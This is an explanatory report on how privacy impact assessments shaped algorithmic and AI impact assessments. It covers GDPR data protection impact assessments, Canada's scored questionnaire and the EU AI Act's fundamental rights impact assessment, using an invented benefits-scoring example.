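# Privacy impact assessments as a template for algorithmic and AI impact assessments

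## Privacy impact assessments, from government practice in the 1990s to the GDPR

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a review of how a system will affect people's privacy and how to avoid or reduce the harm, done before an organisation starts using the system. Public bodies in Canada, New Zealand and Australia developed the practice in the 1990s. In 2002 the US Congress required federal agencies to carry out PIAs. Since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has required companies and public bodies to carry out a version of the PIA when their use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Governments that later wanted to assess algorithms and artificial intelligence before deployment used the PIA as one of their models.

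A PIA differs from other privacy reviews in its timing and scope. A compliance check compares a system with the rules of a particular statute. An audit checks whether people use an existing system as the rules or the organisation's own promises require. A PIA comes earlier than an audit and covers more than a compliance check (Clarke 2009), so it can lead an organisation to conclude that a lawful system is too intrusive to build. In 1977 a US study commission on privacy complained that federal law had "no vehicle" for deciding whether a given record-keeping system should exist at all, and the PIA is partly an attempt to supply one.

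### Precursors and early practice

Clarke traces the PIA to two older practices, technology assessment and the environmental impact statement. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, which the Office of Technology Assessment carried out for the US Congress from 1972 to 1995. An environmental impact statement is a report on environmental effects. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to publish one before taking major actions.

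The environmental precedent had a known weakness. If the law requires only that a statement exist, a harmful project can still go ahead, because the statement's authors can gloss over problems, the press can ignore it, and a government set on development can give little weight to bad findings or public opposition. People who lived near large projects grew cynical about the statements for these reasons. Specialists responded with environmental impact assessment, a fuller procedure in which an agency publishes its plans, consults the public, publishes again and submits the result to review. The statement became the document at the end. Privacy specialists later followed the same path, and from the mid-1990s "privacy impact assessment" replaced the earlier term "privacy impact statement". With the new term came the idea that consultation and publication are as much a part of the exercise as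 the final document.

Some of the questions in privacy impact assessments are older than the term. A 1973 US government report said officials planning a new personal data system should ask what purposes it would serve and how they might achieve them without collecting the data. Australia's Data-Matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990 came even closer to a privacy impact assessment. It required officials to write a protocol that justified the matching programme, named the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them, and recorded any cost-benefit analysis behind the decision.

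Canada supplied much of the early practice. In the 1980s a parliamentary committee recommended that agencies send privacy impact statements to the federal Privacy Commissioner in relevant cases, and the cabinet refused to attach one to every piece of legislation. The provinces acted before the federal government did. Ontario's privacy commissioner published a sample statement with a paper on smart cards in 1993, and a year later recommended a regulation requiring institutions to assess privacy before they introduced any computer information system. In the late 1990s the Management Board Secretariat, a central government agency, replaced the privacy commissioner as the main force behind PIAs in Ontario. By June 1998 the province had made a completed PIA a prerequisite for new government computing projects.

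In 1996 New Zealand's deputy privacy commissioner, Blair Stewart, published two of the first formal papers on privacy impact assessments (PIAs). The commissioner's office began to encourage PIAs during a public dispute over a driver licensing scheme, issued guidance for information-matching programmes in 1999 and published a general handbook in 2002.

Section 208 of the US E-Government Act of 2002 made privacy impact assessments (PIAs) a statutory duty for federal agencies. An agency must carry out a PIA before it develops or buys information technology that handles information about identifiable people, or before it starts certain new electronic collections of such information. The assessment must state what information the agency will collect and why, how it will use the information, who it will share it with, what notice or choice people will have, and how it will keep the information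 secure. A senior official reviews the document, and the agency then publishes it where practicable. Agencies have varied widely in how carefully they do this. In the United Kingdom, the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, published a PIA handbook as non-binding guidance in December 2007. It began with screening questions to determine whether a project needed a full-scale assessment, a smaller one or only a compliance check.

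Clarke offers two explanations for why organisations accepted the extra work of PIAs. The first is that PIAs were a late public reaction against decades of intrusive systems, and that an organisation conducting one gives up some of its power over citizens or customers. The second is that PIAs were ordinary risk management. Schemes had failed because people would not use them or the press attacked them, so managers added privacy to their list of risks. Both explanations fit the history, but they lead to different expectations, since a manager who only wants to protect a project has little reason to let outsiders influence it.

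### The data protection impact assessment

The GDPR's version is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and Article 35 sets out when an organisation needs one and what it must contain. Under the EU's previous law, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, organisations notified regulators about most of their data processing, and regulators checked the risky kinds in advance. The GDPR abolished the general duty to notify and made the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, responsible for assessing the risks. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, describes the result as self-assessed accountability, in which the controller no longer asks for permission but must be able to show its reasoning.

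An invented case illustrates the steps. A public agency that pays housing benefit receives 200,000 applications a year, far more than its caseworkers can examine closely. It plans to use a model trained on past cases to score each application from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to contain an error that affects entitlement. The model uses the application, the applicant's earlier claims and income records from the tax authority. The highest-scoring tenth go to a caseworker, who can ask for documents and decides whether to grant, reduce or refuse the benefit. The agency pays the others after routine checks. A review takes about six weeks, and under the first design the applicant receives nothing in the meantime. The agency is the controller, and the applicants are the data subjects, the people the data are about.

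**Does the agency need a DPIA?** Article 35 requires one if the planned use of personal data would probably put people's rights or freedoms at high risk. Three situations always qualify:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, where decisions with legal or similarly significant effects rest on that evaluation;
- use on a large scale of criminal records, or of the kinds of data that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, among them data on health and biometric data;
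- large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

The benefits-sorting system very probably falls under the first. The caseworker's final say does not exclude it, because the provision covers decisions based on an automated evaluation as well as fully automated ones.

Outside these three situations, the controller must judge for itself whether it needs a DPIA. EU regulators set out nine criteria for this in their 2017 guidelines, known as WP248. They advised that processing that meets two of the criteria will usually need a DPIA, and that meeting one can be enough. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, repeats the nine as tick-boxes in its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). Applied to the benefits agency, the criteria give these results.

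| Criterion | The benefits-sorting system |
|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Met: the model scores each application, partly on the applicant's economic situation |
| Automated decisions with legal or similar effect | Arguable: a caseworker decides, but the score alone holds up the payment |
| Systematic monitoring | Not met: the model runs once for each application |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Arguable: no health data in the first design, but detailed financial records |
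| Large-scale processing | Met: 200,000 applications a year |
| Matching or combining datasets | Met: applications joined to tax records |
| Vulnerable data subjects | Met: applicants need the money and cannot easily object |
| Innovative technology | Arguable: depends on how new such models are to the agency |
| Processing that blocks a right or a service | Arguable: a review delays the benefit and can end in refusal |

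The processing clearly meets four criteria, twice the usual threshold. The agency would also consult its national regulator's list of processing that always needs a DPIA, which Article 35(4) requires every regulator to publish. Regulators may also publish a list of exempt processing.

Article 35(7) of the GDPR requires an assessment to contain at least four elements. The first is a systematic description of the processing and its purposes, which for the agency covers the data sources, the model, the cut-off score and the path of an application through the office. The second is an assessment of necessity and proportionality. The agency has to explain why it needs the tax records and why a less intrusive method, such as a random sample or a few fixed rules, would not find errors as well. Australian officials had to answer much the same question about data matching in 1990. The third is an assessment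 of the risks to the data subjects, and the fourth is the safeguards that the agency plans in response.

Controllers commonly score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. Suppose the agency rates each from one to four and treats a product of nine or more as high. One risk concerns applicants with irregular earnings, such as seasonal workers. Their monthly income rarely matches annual tax records, and caseworkers checked them more often in the past, so the training data contain more recorded errors for them. The model will tend to give them high scores, and people entitled to the benefit will wait six weeks for rent money. The agency rates the likelihood four and the severity three, for a product of twelve.

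As a safeguard, the agency decides to pay the claimed amount provisionally while a review is open. Severity falls to two, but likelihood stays at four because the model still picks out the same people. Multiplying the two gives a residual risk of eight, which is the risk that remains after the planned safeguards. Seasonal workers will still have to produce documents more often than other applicants, and some will have to pay money back. The agency must decide whether it can accept this or should also change the model.

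The agency assigned all of these numbers itself, so the scoring deserves some suspicion. According to a note in the EDPB template, a very severe harm may be unacceptable however unlikely it is. Simply multiplying likelihood by severity can hide such a harm. Low scores also do not protect a controller from its regulator. Rijo notes that the football club FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and was still fined under Article 35.

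A controller that has a data protection officer must seek that officer's advice on the DPIA, but doesn't have to follow it. The officer advises on and monitors compliance, and public authorities must appoint one. Under Article 35(9), the controller must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives, but only "where appropriate". The benefits agency could consult a tenants' association or a claimants' group, either of which might know things about irregular income that its staff don't, or it could decide that consultation was not appropriate.

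**When does the regulator become involved?** Under Article 36, a controller must consult the supervisory authority (the national privacy regulator) before processing begins if high risk remains after the safeguards. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases. In the example, provisional payment lowers the score from twelve to eight, which is below the agency's line for high risk, so the agency does not have to consult. It would have had to if it had judged the severity unchanged or drawn its line at eight. Whether a regulator sees the system before launch thus depends partly on scores and thresholds that the controller sets. A benefits agency may still have to consult whatever the residual risk, because Article 36(5) allows countries to require consultation, or even prior authorisation, for tasks in the public interest, including social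 protection.

The duty continues after launch. Article 35(11) requires a review at least when the risk changes, for instance if the agency started sending the top fifth of applications to review instead of the top tenth, or fed the model data on applicants' disabilities. A controller that omits a required DPIA, or fails to consult when it should, faces a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

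### What the GDPR does not require

Article 35 does not require a controller to publish its DPIA. The regulators' 2017 guidelines encourage controllers to release at least a summary. The EDPB template has a field for stating whether the controller intends to publish the document or share it outside the organisation, but the controller may answer no. An applicant whose payment the benefits agency has delayed may therefore never learn how the agency rated the risk of that delay. The GDPR is weaker on this point than section 208, under which US agencies publish where practicable, and weaker than the environmental procedure, in which agencies published documents before and after consultation so that outsiders could challenge them.

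The GDPR also prescribes no format or scoring method for a DPIA. It does not require an independent assessor, so the team that wants the system can write the assessment. Unless residual risk is high or national law says otherwise, the regulator will usually see a DPIA only if it asks for it.

### The 2026 template and the digital omnibus

Because no format is required, national forms and methods vary widely. The EDPB adopted a common template on 10 March 2026 and announced it on 14 April in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). The controller uses it to work through a description of the processing, its legal basis, the measures that support people's rights, necessity and proportionality, risks, consultation and a decision, in that order.

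The template goes beyond restating the law in two ways. First, it separates harm that follows from the processing as designed from harm caused by accidents, malfunctions and attacks. Many risk assessments concentrate on data breaches and would miss the delay to seasonal workers, which occurs when the benefits model works as planned. Second, on the final page, the controller must tick one of four outcomes: abandon the processing, consult the regulator, approve the processing, or approve it on stated conditions. The template also has fields for how the controller acted on the data protection officer's advice and, if it did not consult data subjects, why not. A controller who fills these in honestly leaves a record of whether the assessment had any effect.

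The template is voluntary, and controllers may keep their own method of risk analysis. The March text was a version for public consultation, which was open until 9 June. The EDPB (2026) said on the consultation page that it would then finalise the template, after which national regulators would adopt it either as their only form or as a master with which their own forms must be compatible. No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026.

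The law firm Matheson concludes in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* that the template may become mandatory under the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to the firm, the EDPB would draft a common template and method, and the Commission would adopt them by an implementing act, a binding measure that puts a law into effect.

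Member states' draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would instead have the EDPB itself issue the template and method, and the Commission could then choose whether to make the template binding. The EDPB would also replace the national lists with two EU-wide lists, one of processing that needs a DPIA and one of processing that does not. It would have to finish all of this within nine months of the date the new regulation applies, and review it at least every three years. National lists would stay valid until the EU lists appeared.

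None of this is law yet. The member states announced their agreed position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), that talks with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has settled its own position. Two parliamentary committees had published a joint draft in June, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) summarised. On 17 November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the GDPR amendments as planned.

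Article 35 therefore applies in its original form. The June draft would change only the article's rules on lists, templates and methods. The benefits agency would look up its system in an EU list and might have to fill in a standard form. The high-risk test, the four things an assessment must contain and the duty to consult under Article 36 would stay the same, and the agency would still not have to publish the completed assessment.

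## AI Now's 2018 proposal and Canada's scored questionnaire

Article 35 of the GDPR lets a controller keep its DPIA private and decide that consultation is not appropriate. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply, the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, proposed a procedure for US public agencies that would allow neither, and called it an algorithmic impact assessment. The term now covers any assessment of what an automated decision system may do to the people it affects. In 2019 Canada's federal government required its own departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment in the form of a scored questionnaire.

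### AI Now's framework

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) places the first review before an agency acquires a system, when officials have not signed a contract and the public and elected representatives can still object. The review would also cover systems an agency gets without buying. For example, the data-analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council.

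The agency then makes four disclosures in a fixed order. It publishes its own definition of an automated decision system, describes each system it uses or plans to use, assesses the system's likely errors, biases and harms, and explains how outside researchers will be able to study it after launch. The definition determines which systems the other three disclosures cover. It needs to be narrow enough to exclude a spell-checker but broad enough to include the software that assigns children to schools. The GDPR's definition of profiling would miss some predictive policing tools, because it concerns individuals and those tools score places.

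For the benefits agency, the self-assessment would cover mostly the same ground as its DPIA, including the delay to seasonal workers. But the agency would have to publish it, in a detailed version for experts and a plain summary for everyone else, and take public comments before deciding to use the model. A claimants' group that thought the agency had overlooked seasonal workers could object in its comments. If the agency did nothing, the group could go to an oversight body or a court, which might stop the agency from using the model. After launch, outside researchers could test whether the model gives applicants with irregular earnings higher scores than their actual errors justify. The agency would renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, with a short update if little had changed.

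Reisman and colleagues include the right to challenge because they fear the assessment could otherwise become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget".

AI Now's 2018 proposal openly borrows from environmental, privacy, data protection and human rights assessments. It takes from the environmental impact statement the idea that the public should see an agency's analysis before the agency commits itself. It credits these statements with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and keeping the public informed about complicated science, but does not claim that they solved environmental problems. It criticizes data protection impact assessments because outside researchers have no built-in role, affected individuals have no procedure for challenging them, and the public does not see them, though organizations may in fact choose to publish them.

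Governments in the United States adopted impact assessments more readily than they gave the public a role in them. New York City passed a law in January 2018 that created a task force on its automated decision systems. The city did not give the members a list of the systems it used, and their November 2019 report made general recommendations without assessing any particular system. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate, first required impact assessments for AI affecting rights or safety. Memorandum M-25-21, which replaced that policy in April 2025, kept the requirement for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test and monitor such systems and seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate. They must also offer people a way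 to appeal decisions, but the memorandum gives outsiders no right to challenge the assessment.

### Canada's AIA tool

Canada's rules took effect in April 2019. Their main text is the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central department that sets administrative policy for the rest of the federal government. The Directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client, so it covers a model that only sorts cases for officials. A department cannot avoid the assessment by judging the risk to be low, whereas a controller sometimes can under the GDPR.

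The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide to the questionnaire, credits "best practices" and consultations with public institutions, academia and civil society. It names no particular model, not even AI Now's, despite the shared name. The dates make it possible that AI Now influenced the tool, but they are not evidence that it did.

In the version of May 2026, a department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, each with points attached.

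| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. A department gets a 15% deduction from that score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that. A department could consult nobody and still get the deduction, because the other mitigation questions carry 87% of the points.

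A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. It publishes the final results on the government's open data portal, in English and French, and must update them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives two versions of many mitigation questions. For example, an official states at the design stage whether the department will consult the clients most affected, and before production whether it did. The first score can therefore depend partly on planned measures, and the department can correct it when it completes the questionnaire again.

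The PIA remains a separate exercise. One mitigation question is whether the department will carry out or update a PIA before launch. Another, in the data part, is whether the system's use of personal information matches the department's existing PIAs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to consult their privacy office and have privacy officials review the results before publication.

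The impact level determines which safeguards a department must adopt. The table lists the main ones from the Directive's April 2023 text. The Secretariat has since amended the Directive, so some details may have changed.

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
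| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top civil servant | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The department must publish the expert review or a plain-language summary of it. At every level, it must also test for bias, monitor results, take legal advice and tell people how they can contest a decision. Explanations become more personal as the level rises. At Level I, a general account of common results is enough. When the department refuses someone a benefit at Level IV, it must tell them the main factors behind the refusal.

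### Scoring the benefits-sorting system

If the benefits agency were a Canadian federal department, it would report that the model supports a decision about social assistance, that it uses personal information from more than one source, and that its training data are biased against people with irregular earnings. If its risk answers came to 92 out of 169 points, or 54%, the model would be at Level III.

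The mitigation threshold is 80% of 77, or 61.6 points. If the agency earns 62 points, a 15% deduction lowers the score from 92 to 78.2, which is 46% of the maximum, and the model drops to Level II. With 61 points, the score stays at 92 and the model remains at Level III.

The one point matters a good deal because Level III has several requirements that Level II does not. At Level III the agency needs its top civil servant's approval, has to send staff on courses and must publish a description of how the model works and what data trained it. A person must also make the final decision. Caseworkers already do that for the applications they review, but the agency would probably have to arrange it for the other 180,000 too. A single point can have this effect only near a boundary between levels. Good safeguards can move a system with a raw score between 51% and 58% from Level III to Level II,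 but a system at 65% stays at Level III however good its safeguards are.

Officials can work all this out in advance, because the Government of Canada has published the questionnaire's code, including the weight of each answer. An earlier online version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, stored answers only on the user's own computer, and users were invited to use it as many times as they needed. This helps a team plan its safeguards early, but it would also help a team looking for the point it still needs.

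The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs an agency that does not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict on mitigation questions, where the agency gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but lenient on risk questions, where ignorance counts as low risk. If the agency could not answer risk questions worth eight of its 92 points, its score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the model would reach Level II without any deduction. An agency that had studied its training data less carefully could therefore face fewer safeguards. The instruction is not limited to the first assessment, where it might be defended because much is unknown at the design stage and the second assessment can fill the gaps. The 2025 wording reduces the problem by letting officials answer "unsure" to a few questions, including the one on bias in the training data, and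 requiring them to explain that answer.

Scores also mean little when compared across versions of the tool. Real Canadian counterparts to the invented model sort employment insurance claims for recalculation. One set of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists such a model with a score of 30 at Level I, and another lists a similar model with a score of 27 at Level II. The lower score can only have produced the higher level if the two versions had different maximum scores.

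### The government's case and its revisions

The officials who run the tool describe it as a work in progress. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, interviewed two of them for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. Dawn Hall defended the score as a way to match requirements to risk, so that minor systems do not have to meet requirements as strict as those for dangerous ones. Benoit Deshaies said that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. IT departments had often completed early assessments alone, without the legal or social expertise that many of the questions require.

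The questionnaire has also grown. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The Secretariat has added questions on personal information, and in 2023 it introduced Gender-based Analysis Plus, a federal method for examining how a measure's effects vary by gender, age, disability, ethnicity and other characteristics. The 2025 wording includes a question on whether the department considered doing the job without automation and, if so, why it preferred to automate. This is close to the necessity test in a DPIA, but a department may answer that it considered no alternative and still proceed.

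Publishing the assessments has also given people outside government information they could use. By August 2024 departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). William Tao, an immigration lawyer, told Kaye that IRCC had published the gender-based analysis along with its assessment of a tool for sorting youth work permits. Lawyers had asked for such analyses before with little success. They learned from this one that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants.

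### Visa triage as applicants see it

IRCC's best-known assessment covers the system that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. The department piloted the system on applications from China in 2018 and also carried out a PIA, described in its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. In January 2022 it extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. IRCC (2022) said then that the system never refuses an application or recommends refusal. It sorts applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible in some routine cases, but an officer still checks for other grounds of refusal afterward. The algorithmic impact assessment put the system at Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

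*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares this assessment and its published expert review with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums, going back to June 2021, and used software to group them by topic. Three of the 42 groups, about 5% of the posts, dealt specifically with visitor visas, and the researchers read and coded these by hand. They found three mismatches, which they call asymmetries.

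- **Epistemic, or about knowledge.** The reviewers praised the model, a decision tree, as transparent. Applicants were left comparing bank balances and refusal letters to guess what the department wanted. One traveller with 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour stopover had received a refusal for insufficient funds.
- **Jurisdictional, or about place.** The documents describe one procedure for everyone. Applicants suspected that nationality, the place of application or an existing US visa made a difference.
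- **Temporal-relational, or about time and relationships.** The documents treat the effects as moderate and reversible. Applicants described waits that upset weddings, jobs and family care, and one pregnant woman wanted her parents with her before the birth.

The posts are a small, self-selected sample, and the posters could not know whether the model had slowed their own cases. Many of the posts discuss refusals, which are issued by officers, not the model. The study is therefore weak evidence that triage harmed anyone, but better evidence that the assessment gives little weight to waiting. The benefits agency could make the same omission, because in the 2025 wording the ratings for reversibility, duration and economic harm all refer to the effects of *the decision*. An official could rate the eventual grant or refusal and leave out the six-week wait before it. The official could still mention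 seasonal workers under a separate question about which groups suffer most from the use of the system.

Das and colleagues also object to the heavy use of yes-or-no questions. By their count, only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer. IRCC reported that it had processes for bias testing and data quality, but it often did not publish the supporting documents, so outsiders could not check its answers. The 2025 wording requires a written reason for each impact rating, which should make the answers easier to question.

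### How many systems have a published assessment?

Canada released its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, from 42 federal institutions. Government employees are the intended users of about 86% of the systems. The researchers saw few completed algorithmic impact assessments among the entries, and they cite an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment.

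These figures do not give a rate of non-compliance, because the Directive applies only to systems that make or support decisions about clients, and many registered systems are chatbots, translators and search tools for staff. But a tool that only employees use can affect the public. The border agency has one that draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods. According to Das and colleagues, its register entry contains almost nothing about how officers review those flags.

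## The fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU AI Act

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) examines how one organisation's use of an AI system may affect people's fundamental rights, which include non-discrimination and social assistance as well as privacy. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires public bodies and some companies to complete a FRIA before they first use certain high-risk systems. Unlike Canada's AIA tool, the FRIA has no points or impact levels. No organisation has had to complete one yet, because the duty applies only from 2 December 2027.

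### Parliament's version and the final law

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal did not include a FRIA. The proposal was mainly a product safety law and put most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, had few duties. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024), who teaches law at the Polytechnic University of Turin, credits the European Parliament with securing the FRIA in response to a proposal that stressed fundamental rights but did too little to protect them. Mantelero argues that the FRIA should draw on experience with the PIA and DPIA, and with the human rights impact assessment, which companies have used to study how projects such as mines affect local people.

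Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 was stricter than the final law. It covered private as well as public deployers of almost every system on the Act's main high-risk list. Deployers other than small and medium-sized companies would have had to involve representatives of the affected people as far as possible, along with bodies such as equality and consumer agencies, and give them six weeks to respond. A deployer that could not produce a detailed plan for reducing the risks would have had to give up using the system.

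Article 27 of the final law contains neither rule. Consultation appears only in a recital, which is explanatory and not binding, and which suggests that deployers could involve affected groups where appropriate. The FRIA is therefore weaker on consultation than the DPIA, because the GDPR's consultation rule, though also limited to "where appropriate", is in a binding article. Parliament had more success on publication. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database and include summaries of the FRIA's findings and of any DPIA. For benefits systems, this part of the database is public, so a claimants' group could read a summary of the agency's assessment but not the assessment itself.

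### Who must carry one out

Article 27 applies to three kinds of deployer:

- bodies governed by public law;
- private organisations that provide public services;
- any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

Public bodies and private providers of public services need a FRIA only for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes education, employment, policing, migration and public benefits. Article 27 exempts one of these areas, critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. AI in regulated products such as medical devices also needs no FRIA unless Annex III lists its use separately. A private employer that sorts job applications with AI normally needs no FRIA, although the Act treats the system as high-risk.

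The benefits agency needs a FRIA because it is a public body and the model is high-risk. Annex III covers systems that authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for public assistance. The company selling the model could not avoid this classification by arguing that the model only prepares a caseworker's decision. Article 6(3) lets providers treat some preparatory tools as not high-risk, but the exception excludes systems that profile people, and this model profiles applicants by scoring them partly on their economic situation.

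### What the assessment contains

If the software company trained the model on the agency's past cases and sells it under the company's own name, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. If the agency had instead commissioned the model and put it into service under the agency's own name, the agency would be both. The table applies the six items in Article 27(1) to the agency.

| Item | What the deployer describes | The benefits agency's answer |
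|---|---|---|
| (a) | The processes in which it will use the system | The model scores each application; a caseworker reviews the highest-scoring tenth; the agency pays the rest after routine checks |
| (b) | The period and frequency of use | Daily for three years, on about 200,000 applications a year |
| (c) | The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants and their households, especially seasonal workers |
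| (d) | The specific risks of harm to them, given the provider's information | Late rent money, repeated checks on the same people, debts if they must repay provisional payments |
| (e) | How it will carry out human oversight, following the provider's instructions | Caseworkers see the reasons for a score and also review a random sample of low-scoring applications |
| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | A named manager can suspend the model; applicants can challenge their selection for review as well as a refusal |

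The list has no equivalent of the DPIA's test of necessity and proportionality, so an agency can complete the FRIA without justifying its decision to use a model. Item (f) covers what happens after harm occurs, so an agency could answer it fully by describing a good complaints procedure, without changing the model's design.

After the assessment, the agency must send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises compliance with the AI Act. The agency does not have to wait for an answer, whereas it would if it had to consult the privacy regulator about its DPIA. Deployers may skip this notification if the authority has allowed early use of a system for exceptional reasons, such as public security. National bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request the documents from the authority when they need them for their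 work.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the agency may rely on its earlier FRIAs or on the provider's existing impact assessment. The agency must update the information if it considers that any of the six items has changed, but Article 27 does not expressly require it to notify the authority again.

The penalties are also less clear than for a DPIA. The AI Act sets fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of listed duties, but the list does not include the FRIA duty in Article 27. Member states decide the penalty for a deployer that skips a FRIA.

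### The postponement and the draft template

Deployers were originally due to start these assessments on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Lawmakers said they postponed the date because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

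Systems already in use on the new date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If the benefits agency launched its model in November 2027, it could probably delay the FRIA for more than two and a half years, but the GDPR would require a DPIA before launch. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the European Digital Rights network and other civil society groups, warns that the delay gives providers a reason to bring systems to market before the deadline.

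Article 27(5) requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, to write a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and adds questions to guide deployers through each part. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft. An explanatory notice covers who must carry out a FRIA, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations.

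The public can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. In April 2025, national human rights institutions had asked for meaningful consultation on it through their European network, ENNHRI (2025). The AI Office also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, in a call that closed on 4 December. Deployers will have to use the final template, whereas the EDPB's DPIA template is voluntary. The Commission also plans a version that deployers can fill in online. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers public authorities more help and divides the work into five phases.

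### What the deployer can know

The agency depends on the software company for items (d) and (e). Article 13 of the Act requires providers to supply instructions that describe a system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The company might report error rates by age and sex but not for people with irregular earnings, because it never measured that group. If the agency relied on the instructions alone, its FRIA could leave out the main risk.

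The agency can check irregular earnings itself, since it has the income records. It would be harder to find out whether the applicants the model selects mostly share an ethnic background, because the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity. Article 4a, which the European Union added to the Act in July 2026, allows deployers to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterward. The article does not require an agency to look for this kind of bias.

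The same regulation strengthened the rights of an organisation that changes a system enough to become its new provider. The original provider must normally tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it technical access for testing. Article 27 gives an ordinary deployer no such right, so the agency would need to ask for test results and access in the purchase contract. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, which is also when AI Now wanted the first review to take place.

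### Rating each right separately

The six items do not include a method for deciding how serious a risk is. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers one to researchers who apply for EU funding. The note is advice, not official EU guidance, but Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act.

Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes the Commission's method. The assessor takes one right at a time and rates the likelihood and severity of harm as low, medium, high or very high. Likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach. Severity depends on how grave the harm is and how much effort it would take to reverse. The assessor then combines the two ratings into an overall level for that right, without calculating a numeric total or averaging across rights.

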